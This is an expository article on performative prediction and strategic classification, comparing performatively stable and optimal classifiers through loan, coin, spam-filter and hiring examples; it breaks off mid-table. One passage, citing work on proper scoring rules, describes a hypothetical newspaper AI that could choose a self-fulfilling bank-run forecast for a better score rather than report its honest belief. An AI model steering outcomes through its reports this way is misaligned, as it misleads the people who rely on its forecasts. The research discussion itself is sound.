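# Performatively stable and performatively optimal classifiers: why they can differ in strategic classification

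## What happens when people adapt to the classifier that judges them?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. A bank uses one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, and a university may use one to decide whom to admit. Usually a computer works out the rule from records of past cases. When people want a particular result and know something about the rule, some of them will change the information it uses, and the people it then classifies will no longer resemble those in the records.

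In strategic classification, people know the classifier's rule and change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. It is part of performative prediction, the study of predictive models whose deployment changes the data they are used on. Researchers in both fields use two notions of a good classifier. A classifier is performatively stable if retraining it after people react would leave it unchanged, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once everyone has reacted. The stable and optimal classifiers are often different.

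### A bank and its applicants

Suppose a bank deploys the classifier. For each past borrower, it has features x, such as income, the number of open credit lines and the share of the credit limit in use. It also knows the outcome y, which is whether the borrower repaid. The bank uses these records to fit a model with parameters θ (in the simplest case, one weight per feature) that turns an applicant's features into a score, and it lends to people whose scores are good enough.

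A loss function ℓ measures the error of each prediction. The loss can be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or it can be the squared gap between score and outcome. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the distribution of applicants. Ordinary supervised learning tries to find the θ with the lowest risk and assumes that the distribution stays the same whichever model the bank deploys.

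Applicants have good reason to upset that assumption. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its name and a much-repeated example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a model fitted to old records would give it weight. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who learn that the number matters can buy books that nobody reads. There is some empirical evidence that such reactions are large enough to matter. In a large field experiment in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), decision rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to manipulate did better than rules from standard supervised learning.

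The usual model gives each applicant a gain u(x′, θ) from presenting features x′ to model θ, and a cost c(x′, x) of changing the original features x to x′. The applicant's best response is the x′ that maximizes gain minus cost. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, lists the forms that researchers mostly use. The gain is either the score itself, so that every extra point helps, or a fixed reward for passing a threshold. The cost is either proportional to the distance moved or equal to the difference between a value assigned to the new features and one assigned to the old. A cost that grows with the square of the distance is also common. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, defend it with the example of income, which a second job can raise a little but which is very hard to raise a lot. Changes to features that nobody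 can alter, such as date of birth, get an infinite cost.

### From spam filters to loan applicants

This idea grew out of work on spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described how spammers beat early filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation. They modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who disguises a message only when the benefit of getting past the filter outweighs the downside of disguising it. For example, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops selling the product. Methods for data that drift over time already existed, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that these did not let the drift depend on the classifier.

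In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the email provider commits to a filter and the sender responds after seeing it. With a squared-distance cost, the sender's best response moves each message along the filter's weight vector, as also happens with the loan applicants below. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a version in which neither side moves first and the two sides' interests need not be directly opposed.

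A bank or college can share interests with its applicants. Hardt and his co-authors noted that both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. Their game has a player called Jury, who publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant, who knows the classifier and can change the input at a cost. Rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 from acceptance. Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that secures acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. Jury succeeds when its verdict on the changed input matches the true class of the original. The classifier is public by design. Hardt and his co-authors argued that secrecy is a weak defence because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and that regulators sometimes demand openness.

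Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021; first version 2020) placed this game inside a more general framework in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts, which can happen without any gaming. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which may then cause the applicant to default. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use this as their leading example in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to forecast. Perdomo and colleagues brought it into machine learning, where the standard theory of minimising expected loss had assumed that a model's predictions leave the data unchanged.

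### The distribution map

The central device of the framework is the distribution map, D(θ). It assigns to each model θ the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the institution deploys that model. The framework itself is silent on why the data change. Strategic classification fills that gap with the best response, and Perdomo and colleagues give the recipe for drawing one data point from D(θ):

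1. Draw an applicant with features x and outcome y from the base distribution, which is the population before anyone reacts to a classifier.
2. Compute the applicant's best response x′ to the model θ.
3. Record the pair (x′, y).

Their own simulation used 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset as the base distribution. Applicants could change three of the ten features: the number of open credit lines, how much they used those lines, and the number of real-estate loans.

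The third step of the recipe assumes that the features change but the outcome does not, so an applicant who would have defaulted before the manipulation will still default after it. Podimata gives the example of someone who gets a better credit score by taking out more credit cards, without becoming any more creditworthy. But a student who studies harder to pass an admissions test does become a better candidate. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the fixed outcome as often too restrictive for this reason. It models classifiers that prompt both manipulation and real improvement, whereas the basic model includes only manipulation.

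The map also makes the simplifying assumption that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed before. It describes the population only after everyone has finished adapting, which for loans could take years. And it assumes that applicants can respond to the model's exact parameters, although, as Podimata says, people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them. It is hard to say how inaccurate these assumptions make the map, because Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Experimenters normally assume one, often by applying a formula for the best response to a real but static dataset.

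### How far each applicant moves

The standard formula comes from a case simple enough to work by hand. Let there be one feature x and let the score be θx, with a higher score better for the applicant. The gain from presenting x′ is θx′, and the cost is (x′ − x)²/(2ε), where ε is a positive number that is large when changes are cheap. The applicant chooses x′ to maximise

θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

Each further unit of x′ adds θ to the score. At the point x′, the cost is rising at a rate of (x′ − x)/ε per unit. The applicant keeps going until the two rates are equal, which gives

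x′ = x + εθ.

With θ = 2 and ε = 0.5, for example, the applicant moves by 1. That adds 2 to the score and costs 1, for a net gain of 1. Moving by 2 would add 4 and cost 4, for a net gain of 0.

Papers write this result differently. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) uses the same positive shift. Perdomo and colleagues use x − εθ because their score is the probability of default, which applicants want to lower. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) sets the cost to c(x′ − x)², so ε = 1/(2c) and doubling c halves the movement.

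If the bank replaces θ with another value θ′, each applicant ends up ε|θ − θ′| away from where the old model would have put them. So ε, known in the literature as the sensitivity, measures how strongly the population reacts to a change of model. The shift εθ does not depend on x. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) proves the equivalent result for any number of features. With a linear score and a quadratic cost, the best change is the same whatever feature values a person starts with. If everyone faces the same costs, every score therefore rises by the same amount (εθ² in the case of one feature) and the ranking of applicants stays the same. Every applicant has incurred the cost of changing, and the bank's scores are now all too high.

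### Two kinds of risk, and retraining

Once the data depend on the model, "the expected loss of model θ" is ambiguous, since one has to say on whose data. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that it induces itself:

PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) when z = (x, y) comes from D(θ).

The decoupled risk, DPR(φ, θ), is the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ induces. The performative risk is the special case in which the two models are the same, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

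While φ is in use, the bank can collect data from D(φ) and estimate DPR(φ, θ) for any candidate θ without deploying it. It cannot estimate PR(θ) from the same data, because nobody has yet reacted to θ. To estimate PR(θ), the bank has to deploy θ or know how applicants would respond to it.

Institutions commonly retrain their models. The bank deploys a model θ₀, collects the data it induces, fits the best model to those data, deploys that one, and repeats. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimises DPR(θₜ, θ). Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization, and Dalvi and colleagues had already sketched a similar alternation between filter and spammer. This idealised procedure leaves out two problems that arise with loans. Each round would be slow, since the bank may wait years to see who defaults. The data can also be incomplete, because a lender's later records may include only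 the loans it approved, as Fybish and Susnjak point out.

A small example shows the two risks at work. Measure the feature and the outcome from their averages before any manipulation, scale the feature to have variance 1, and let the outcome be exactly s times the original feature. The bank uses the score θx, with no constant term that could absorb a general rise in the feature, and squared loss. When φ is in use every applicant's feature is higher by εφ and every outcome is what it was, so

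DPR(φ, θ) = (s − θ)² + ε²φ²θ²

PR(θ) = (s − θ)² + ε²θ⁴.

The first term in each line is the loss from the wrong slope, and the second is the loss from inflated features. The table shows the bank over four rounds with s = 1 and ε = 0.5.

| Round | Data used for fitting | Fitted θ | Loss on those data | Loss after applicants react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before any reaction | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
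| 2 | Induced by θ = 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.142 |
| 3 | Induced by θ = 0.800 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.157 |
| 4 | Induced by θ = 0.862 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 0.151 |

In the first round, the bank expects a perfect fit, but everyone moves up by 0.5, so the scores are all 0.5 too high. Retraining lowers the slope θ to 0.8. Applicants now have less to gain and move by only 0.4, and the loss falls by more than the bank predicted from its data. On the new data, a slope of 0.862 fits better than 0.8, so the bank switches to it, even though the second-round model has the lowest performative risk of the four. Applicants then move further and the loss rises.

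## What are stability and optimality, and why do they differ?

If the bank in the last table keeps retraining, its slope settles at about 0.848. This slope is performatively stable because no other slope has a lower loss on the data that 0.848 induces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The performatively optimal slope, which has the lowest loss after applicants react, is about 0.771. Its loss is 0.141, compared with 0.152 for the stable slope. If the bank started at 0.771, retraining would move it to a steeper slope, which fits the data induced by 0.771 better.

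### The two definitions

Perdomo and colleagues define both properties with the decoupled risk DPR(φ, θ), the loss of θ on φ's data. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ) for every model θ.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if

DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every model θ.

The left-hand side of each line is the model's performative risk, and the right-hand side is the risk of an alternative model. For stability, the alternative's risk is measured on the data that the original model induces, while for optimality it is measured on the data that the alternative induces after people have reacted to it. "Every model" means every model that the institution is willing to consider, such as all linear scores, so both properties depend on this set of models as well as on the loss function.

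Decoupled risks can be pictured as a table. Each row stands for the model that induced the data, and each column for the model whose loss the institution measures on those data. The diagonal holds the performative risks. A stable model's diagonal entry is the lowest in its row. An optimal model has the lowest entry on the diagonal, so its performative risk is never higher than a stable model's. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw the same picture as a contour map.

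An institution can test for stability with data from a single deployment. In the procedure Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, it collects data while the model is in use, fits the best model to them, and checks whether the deployed model does at least as well on those data. Data from a single deployment are not enough to test for optimality, because one row of the table does not, in general, reveal the rest of the diagonal. A bank could use an optimal model for years without being able to confirm that it was optimal, and throughout that time another model could look better on the bank's own data.

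Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every model is stable but only one is optimal. The model predicts θx for a person with a positive feature x, where θ is zero or more. The prediction is self-fulfilling, so outcomes average exactly θx whatever θ is, and retraining never changes the model. But outcomes also spread out more widely as θ grows, so the squared loss grows with θ² and only θ = 0 is optimal. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people who voice their ideas are reassured but do not find out whether those ideas are reasonable outside their own community.

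An optimal model can exist even when no model is stable. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is its squared distance from the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The optimal forecast is ½, with a loss of ¼, because any other forecast ends up more than ½ away from the outcome. But a forecast of ½ produces outcomes of 0, so retraining moves the forecast to 0. That produces outcomes of 1, so retraining moves it to 1, and it then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also gives an example with an optimum at ½ and no stable point.

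In the 1950s, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, studied a question related to stability, which was when a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square, with both between 0 and 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes. In the example with no stable point, the curve jumps over the diagonal at ½.

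A forecast that comes true exactly has no error, so in the economists' setting it is optimal as well as stable. A machine learning model usually has some error even at a stable point, and a different model may have less error on the data it induces.

### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the outcome Y is either 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. When ε is positive, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, much as a high interest rate can push a borrower who looks risky into default.

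Suppose model φ is in use, and write q = μ + εφ, so that the true chance is ½ + qX. The expected squared loss of model θ is then

DPR(φ, θ) = ¼ − q² + (θ − q)².

The term ¼ − q² is the variance of the outcome, which no forecast can remove. The term (θ − q)² is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance.

With the data held fixed, the best θ closes the gap, so θ = q. A stable model must satisfy this when φ is the model itself, which means θ = μ + εθ, or

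θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

For the optimal model, first put θ in place of φ, which gives PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². When ε is below ½, this is lowest at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model is 0.25 and the optimal model is 0.333. A model fitted as though forecasts had no influence would be 0.2. The table gives the decoupled risks of all three.

| Model that induced the data | Loss of θ = 0.200 | Loss of θ = 0.250 | Loss of θ = 0.333 |
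|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| 0.250 | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| 0.333 | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

In the middle row, the model 0.25 has the lowest loss on the data it induced. The lowest loss on the diagonal is 0.1833, in the bottom row, but the model 0.25 has an even lower loss on that row's data. An institution that used the optimal model and then retrained would therefore replace it.

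The optimal model has a lower loss because it makes the outcome more predictable. When X = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance, which matches the true chance. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, while the true chance under that model is 76.7%. This overstatement adds 0.0044 to the loss, but it also pushes the true odds further from even. That reduces the variance of the outcome from 0.1875 to 0.1789, which lowers the loss by about twice as much as the overstatement raises it.

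*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a problem of honesty. A proper scoring rule scores forecasters so that they do best in expectation by reporting what they believe, provided that the report cannot affect the event. Squared loss is equivalent to one such rule. If the report does affect the event, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. In the paper's simulations of a simple artificial setting, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

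They also give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. The expected squared loss of an accurate prediction p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.24 at 60%. So a forecaster who cared only about this loss would prefer a very likely run to an uncertain one, and would be indifferent between a very likely run and a very unlikely one, because the loss measures accuracy and not the harm a run does.

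### Why retraining misses the optimum

The general reason lies in the gradient of the performative risk, which is its rate of change as θ changes. A small change in θ affects the risk in two ways. It changes the predictions made about the current data, and it changes the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, built an optimisation method on this split. For a model with one parameter,

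PR′(θ) = model term + reaction term.

The model term is the rate of change of DPR(φ, θ) in θ with φ held fixed, and the reaction term is its rate of change in φ with θ held fixed. Both are taken at φ = θ. If p_θ(z) is the probability, or probability density, of the data point z under D(θ), then

model term = the expected value of ∂ℓ(z; θ)/∂θ

reaction term = the expected value of ℓ(z; θ) × ∂ log p_θ(z)/∂θ,

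with z drawn from D(θ) in both cases. The factor ∂ log p_θ(z)/∂θ is the proportional rate at which the data point z becomes more common as θ rises. The reaction term is therefore negative when a higher θ makes costly cases rarer, and positive when it makes them more common.

In the coin example, at the stable point of 0.25 with X = 1, the loss is 0.0625 if Y = 1 and 0.5625 if Y = 0. Raising θ moves probability from Y = 0 to Y = 1 at a rate of ε = 0.2, so the reaction term is 0.2 × (0.0625 − 0.5625) = −0.1. The model term is zero because the forecast is accurate. The total is therefore −0.1, which means a slightly higher θ would have a lower performative risk. At the optimum of 0.333, the model term of 0.133 and the reaction term of −0.133 cancel.

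Retraining finds the best θ for data that it treats as fixed. When it converges, the model term is zero, but retraining has not accounted for the reaction term. Miller and colleagues say this is why retraining fails to optimise the performative risk. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two terms as the standard risk gradient and the indirect effect through the distribution shift.

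If an optimum lies inside the permitted range and the risk is smooth there, the two terms must add up to zero. A stable model can meet that condition only if its reaction term is zero too. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is rare for probability forecasts. If the link between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and spread-out family, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both optimal and accurate. Real reactions are not random draws, though, and some have a structure that makes a stable model optimal.

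A zero gradient also does not prove that a model is optimal, because the point may be only a local minimum, or even a maximum. When the data jump as θ changes, as in the example with no stable point, the gradient may not exist.

The reaction term can be very large. Hamaguchi and colleagues give the example of a seller who raises prices while ignoring the resulting fall in sales. Suppose the profit margin on each item is θ, expected sales are 10 − θ, and the loss is minus the expected profit, or −θ(10 − θ). The optimal margin is 5, for an expected profit of 25. But a seller who treats current sales as fixed expects to gain by raising the margin as long as anyone is buying, so the only stable margin is 10, where expected sales and profit are both zero. An example by Izzo and colleagues has the same form, and its stable value is also twice the optimal one.

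People's reactions can make the stable and optimal forecasts differ even when they don't change the average outcome. Miller and colleagues consider a forecast θ of a quantity whose mean is always m but whose standard deviation is εθ. Retraining leads to the stable forecast, m, whatever the value of ε. The optimal forecast is m/(1 + ε²), which is below the mean but makes the quantity less variable. With m = 1 and ε = 0.5, the optimal forecast is 0.8. Half the expected squared error is 0.1 at the optimum and 0.125 at the stable point.

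Reactions can also change what people are able to do. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies an employer who hires workers whose test results exceed a threshold. Workers can become skilled at a cost, and do so if the expected gain in wages is large enough, so the share of skilled workers depends on the threshold. Under a stable policy, the employer has chosen the best threshold for the current share, while under an optimal policy the employer has also taken into account how the threshold changes that share. In game theory, the stable policy is a Nash equilibrium and the optimal policy is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

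For a larger change, from a model φ already in use to a new model θ, the split becomes

PR(θ) = DPR(φ, θ) + [DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(φ, θ)].

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) bases an optimisation method on this equation. Data from the current population are enough to estimate the first part, but not the part in brackets, which is the effect of the population's response. The risk can be lowered by fitting the current data well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by moving the population to where the loss is lower, which they call steering.

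### Stable and optimal scores for loan applicants

We can calculate both models for a strategic population in the loan example. Let x₀ be an applicant's original feature, with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is y = s·x₀ + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and is independent of x₀. The bank uses the score θx, again with no constant term, and its loss is ½(y − θx)², where the ½ simplifies the derivatives. As before, applicants present x = x₀ + εφ when model φ is in use.

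The error of model θ on these data is

y − θx = (s − θ)x₀ − εφθ + noise.

When one squares this and takes the average, the cross terms vanish, because x₀ and the noise both average zero and are independent. Leaving out the constant contribution of the noise,

DPR(φ, θ) = ½(s − θ)² + ½ε²φ²θ².

With φ fixed, the derivative in θ is −(s − θ) + ε²φ²θ. Setting it to zero gives the retraining rule θ = s/(1 + ε²φ²). A stable model reproduces itself under this rule, so φ = θ and

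θ + ε²θ³ = s.

The reaction term is the derivative in φ, which is ε²φθ², or ε²θ³ when φ = θ. Adding it to the model term and setting the total to zero gives the condition for the optimum:

θ + 2ε²θ³ = s.

The extra term ε²θ³ is the marginal harm from applicants' reactions. Each equation has exactly one solution because its left-hand side always rises with θ. The performative risk curves upward everywhere, so the solution of the second equation is the risk's global minimum. If s is positive and applicants react, the optimal slope is smaller than the stable slope.

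Now let s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5. The table compares the stable and optimal models with a naive model, which the bank fits to data collected before anyone reacted.

| Model | Slope θ | Applicants' shift | Loss from wrong slope | Loss from inflated features | Total loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.250 | 0.625 | 0.0000 | 0.3052 | 0.3052 |
| Stable | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.0313 | 0.1250 | 0.1563 |
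| Optimal | 0.893 | 0.447 | 0.0636 | 0.0796 | 0.1432 |

The stable model has roughly half the loss of the naive one. The optimal model lowers the loss by about another 8%, because it gives the feature less weight than the bank's data would justify and so leaves applicants less reason to inflate it. The optimal model was more extreme than the stable one in the coin example, where a stronger forecast made the outcome easier to predict, but it is less extreme here because a steeper score makes the features more misleading.

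When a bank moves from the stable slope of 1 to the optimal slope of 0.893, its loss on the current data rises from 0.156 to 0.163. Applicants then inflate their features less, which lowers the loss by 0.020 to 0.143. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the bank loses 0.007 on learning but gains 0.020 from steering.

Retraining from the naive model produces slopes of 1.25, 0.899, 1.040 and 0.984, which then approach 1. The slope of 0.899 is very close to the optimum, with a loss of 0.1432, but only by chance. On the data it induces, a slope of 1.040 appears to lower the loss to 0.131. When the bank switches to that slope, applicants inflate their features more and the loss rises to 0.168. Even if the bank started from the exact optimum, a slope of 1.042 would have the lowest loss on its data, and retraining would move it back towards the stable model.

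## Which equilibria of the game are they?

A bank that deploys the optimal slope has a reason to change it once applicants have reacted. Game theory studies many situations like this, where the result depends on who moves first and whether that player can move again. Here the players are the bank and its applicants.

In the basic model, an applicant's best response depends on the deployed model but not on what other applicants do, so it makes no difference whether one player moves all the applicants or each applicant moves separately. Brückner and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for their spam game, which has the same equilibria whether one player alters all the messages or a separate player alters each one.

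### Stable models and Nash equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each the best response to the other. Suppose the bank uses a stable model θ and applicants have responded optimally to it. Applicants cannot gain by changing their features again while the model stays the same. The bank cannot lower its loss by changing the model while the features stay the same, because a stable model has the lowest loss on the data it induces. The model and the applicants' response are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

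Conversely, the bank's model in a Nash equilibrium is stable. Applicants respond optimally to the deployed model θ, so the data are D(θ), and θ is the best model for those data, which is the definition of stability. This assumes that each applicant has only one best response or a fixed way of breaking ties. Hardt and colleagues, for example, assume that an applicant who is indifferent between moving and staying will stay.

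In the loan example with s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, the stable slope of 1 and the applicants' shift of 0.5 are best responses to each other. Under repeated retraining, the two players take turns responding to each other, and if the process converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for problems in which the institution seeks the decision that minimizes its objective while satisfying a safety constraint with high probability. The agent's response to the decision changes the distribution that determines this probability.

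### Optimal models and Stackelberg equilibria

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower responds after seeing it. If the bank leads, it knows that a model θ will produce the data D(θ), so it compares models by their performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the leader's best choice is then the performatively optimal model by definition. Hardt and colleagues had already set up strategic classification as a Stackelberg game, and their "strategic maximum" is the highest accuracy any classifier can achieve once applicants have responded. Miller and colleagues note that researchers in strategic classification had been implicitly studying performative optima before the term existed.

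Kehrenberg and colleagues use the game-theoretic terms differently. They call the leader's best action, together with the follower's reply, the Nash equilibrium, so they match Nash equilibrium with performative optimality. This is correct if the follower's strategy is a plan that specifies a response to every possible model, because the bank then can't do better than the optimal model. But if the follower's strategy is just the features that applicants present, the optimal model is generally not part of a Nash equilibrium, because the bank could gain by refitting while those features stayed the same. Brückner and colleagues use the term in this second sense, for a game in which both players act at the same time, and stable models are Nash equilibria in this sense.

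### What commitment is worth

In the loan example, a bank at the optimal slope of 0.893 has an incentive to refit to 1.042, which would lower its loss from 0.143 to 0.130 if applicants' features stayed the same. But applicants would respond, and the loss would rise to 0.169. The bank therefore does better if it can commit to keeping its original slope. Applicants also have to believe the commitment, since those who expect a refit may prepare for a steeper slope than the one announced.

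Committing to a slope slightly below the stable value of 1 lowers the loss. A slope of 0.99 adds only about 0.00006 to the loss on the current data, but applicants then shift less, which reduces the loss by about 0.0024.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) made this argument in economics in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In their model, people differ in their natural feature x₀, which the institution wants to know, and in their gaming ability g, which determines how much they respond to incentives. In the simplest version, a person who faces a weight θ presents x = x₀ + θg. The institution estimates x₀ as θx plus a constant, and its loss is the squared error.

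This model avoids a weakness of the loan example, in which everyone shifts by the same amount, so the bank could cancel the shift by adding a constant to its score. Frankel and Kartik's institution also has a constant, but it cannot cancel differences in gaming ability. The institution cannot tell whether a person with a high x has a high natural feature or is good at gaming.

They divide the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the institution used the best linear estimate from its data. Misallocation loss is the additional error from using some other rule. The table gives both parts for their numerical example, in which x₀ and g are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

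| Rule | Weight θ | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Stable | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.000 | 0.318 |
| Optimal | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

The naive rule, fitted to data from before anyone reacted, is no better than ignoring the feature and giving everyone the same estimate. The stable rule has no misallocation loss because it makes the best use of its data. The optimal rule gives the feature less weight than its data would justify, which makes the data more informative. If the institution refitted after people had responded to the optimal rule, it would choose a weight of 0.74, higher than even the stable weight.

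Frankel and Kartik proved that the optimal weight in their model is lower than any positive stable weight. When natural features and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is between 79% and 100% of the stable weight. The benefit of commitment can be much larger when the two have a strong negative correlation. In an extreme case, the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the optimal rule is almost perfectly accurate. But the direction of the result depends on what the institution wants to know. For example, a college that places enough value on gaming ability, in this case the ability to study for a test, may do better to give the test more weight.

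Commitment may also be impossible in a competitive market. Frankel and Kartik point out that if many banks use the same credit data, a bank that deliberately underuses them puts itself at a disadvantage. It loses money by making less accurate decisions, but does little to reduce manipulation because applicants respond to the market as a whole. Frankel and Kartik treat the stable rule as a prediction of what will happen in such a market. The optimal rule is then what a government might require, or what banks might agree on if they colluded.

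### When people cannot see the model

A Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the followers know what the leader has done. Brückner and colleagues call this "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because email providers and credit card companies do not fully disclose their security measures. A filter designed for perfectly informed spammers may lose accuracy by preventing evasion that real spammers could not manage. Brückner and colleagues therefore propose using the Nash equilibrium of a game in which the provider and the senders act simultaneously.

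This choice makes sense when the model is secret. If senders cannot see the filter, changing it cannot influence their messages, so the provider gains nothing by underusing its data and should use the best filter for the messages it expects. But the Nash approach also has demanding assumptions. Both sides must act rationally and know each other's costs and possible actions. There should also be only one equilibrium, because if each side prepares for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues derived conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. These require the product of the penalties on complex filters and on altered messages to be large enough.

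In one test, researchers compared ordinary logistic regression with a Nash version on emails from a service provider. They scored each spam filter by its F-measure, which combines the share of flagged emails that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags, and has a maximum of 1. On unaltered messages, the ordinary filter scored 0.957 and the Nash filter 0.924. When the researchers altered the messages as the equilibrium predicted, the ordinary filter fell to 0.912, while the Nash filter scored 0.925.

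They also trained filters on older emails and tested them on later ones, since real spammers may not follow an equilibrium. Across four collections of emails, the Nash filters won more comparisons than they lost against every other type of filter. This is evidence that anticipating the senders' response helps. It does not show that Nash filters are better than Stackelberg filters, which the comparison did not include. For loans and admissions, the case for Nash equilibria also depends on keeping the rule secret, and Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defence.

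### When the institution updates faster than applicants

In the usual Stackelberg model, applicants finish adapting before the institution changes its classifier again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* and argue that the slower player is effectively the leader. The faster player has time to reach its best response between the slower player's moves, so the slower player can plan for that response.

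If a provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers do best to adapt to that filter. If the provider instead retrains it every few hours while spammers revise their messages once a week, the filter that spammers see when they write a message will have been replaced by the time most copies arrive. They then do better to choose messages that will lead to a favourable filter after retraining. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

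They illustrate the effect with a linear regression. In the version with one feature, the outcome is s times the original feature, plus noise. As in the loan example, the bank scores applicants with θx and measures its loss as half the squared error. Applicants can shift their feature by up to r at no cost, but no further. Let s = 1 and r = 2.

If the bank leads, applicants move the full distance of 2 for any positive slope. The retraining rule from the loan example, s/(1 + shift²), gives a slope of 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2 on the resulting data. This model is both stable and optimal, because applicants would move just as far if the slope were slightly different. The bank's loss above noise is 0.40, and each applicant's score rises by 2 × 0.2 = 0.40.

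If applicants lead, they know that a shift of m will cause the bank to refit its slope to 1/(1 + m²). The table shows the results of different shifts.

| Applicants' shift m | Bank's refitted slope | Applicants' gain in score | Bank's loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.346 |
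| 2.0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Applicants gain most from a shift of 1. Beyond that point, the bank reduces the slope so much that further movement lowers their scores. When applicants lead, their gain is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.40, and the bank's loss falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides strictly prefer applicants to lead whenever r is greater than 1. When r is 1 or less, applicants move as far as they can whoever leads, so the order makes no difference.

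The slope of 0.5 is neither stable nor optimal. If the bank fixed it permanently, applicants would move the full distance of 2 and the bank's loss would be 0.625. The loss is only 0.25 because applicants move less to avoid a flatter slope. The bank can therefore do better than at the performative optimum, where applicants respond fully.

In the loan example, where moving has a quadratic cost, all three outcomes differ. The table again uses s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5.

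| Who leads | Slope θ | Applicants' shift | Bank's loss above noise | Applicants' gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (optimal model) | 0.893 | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.200 |
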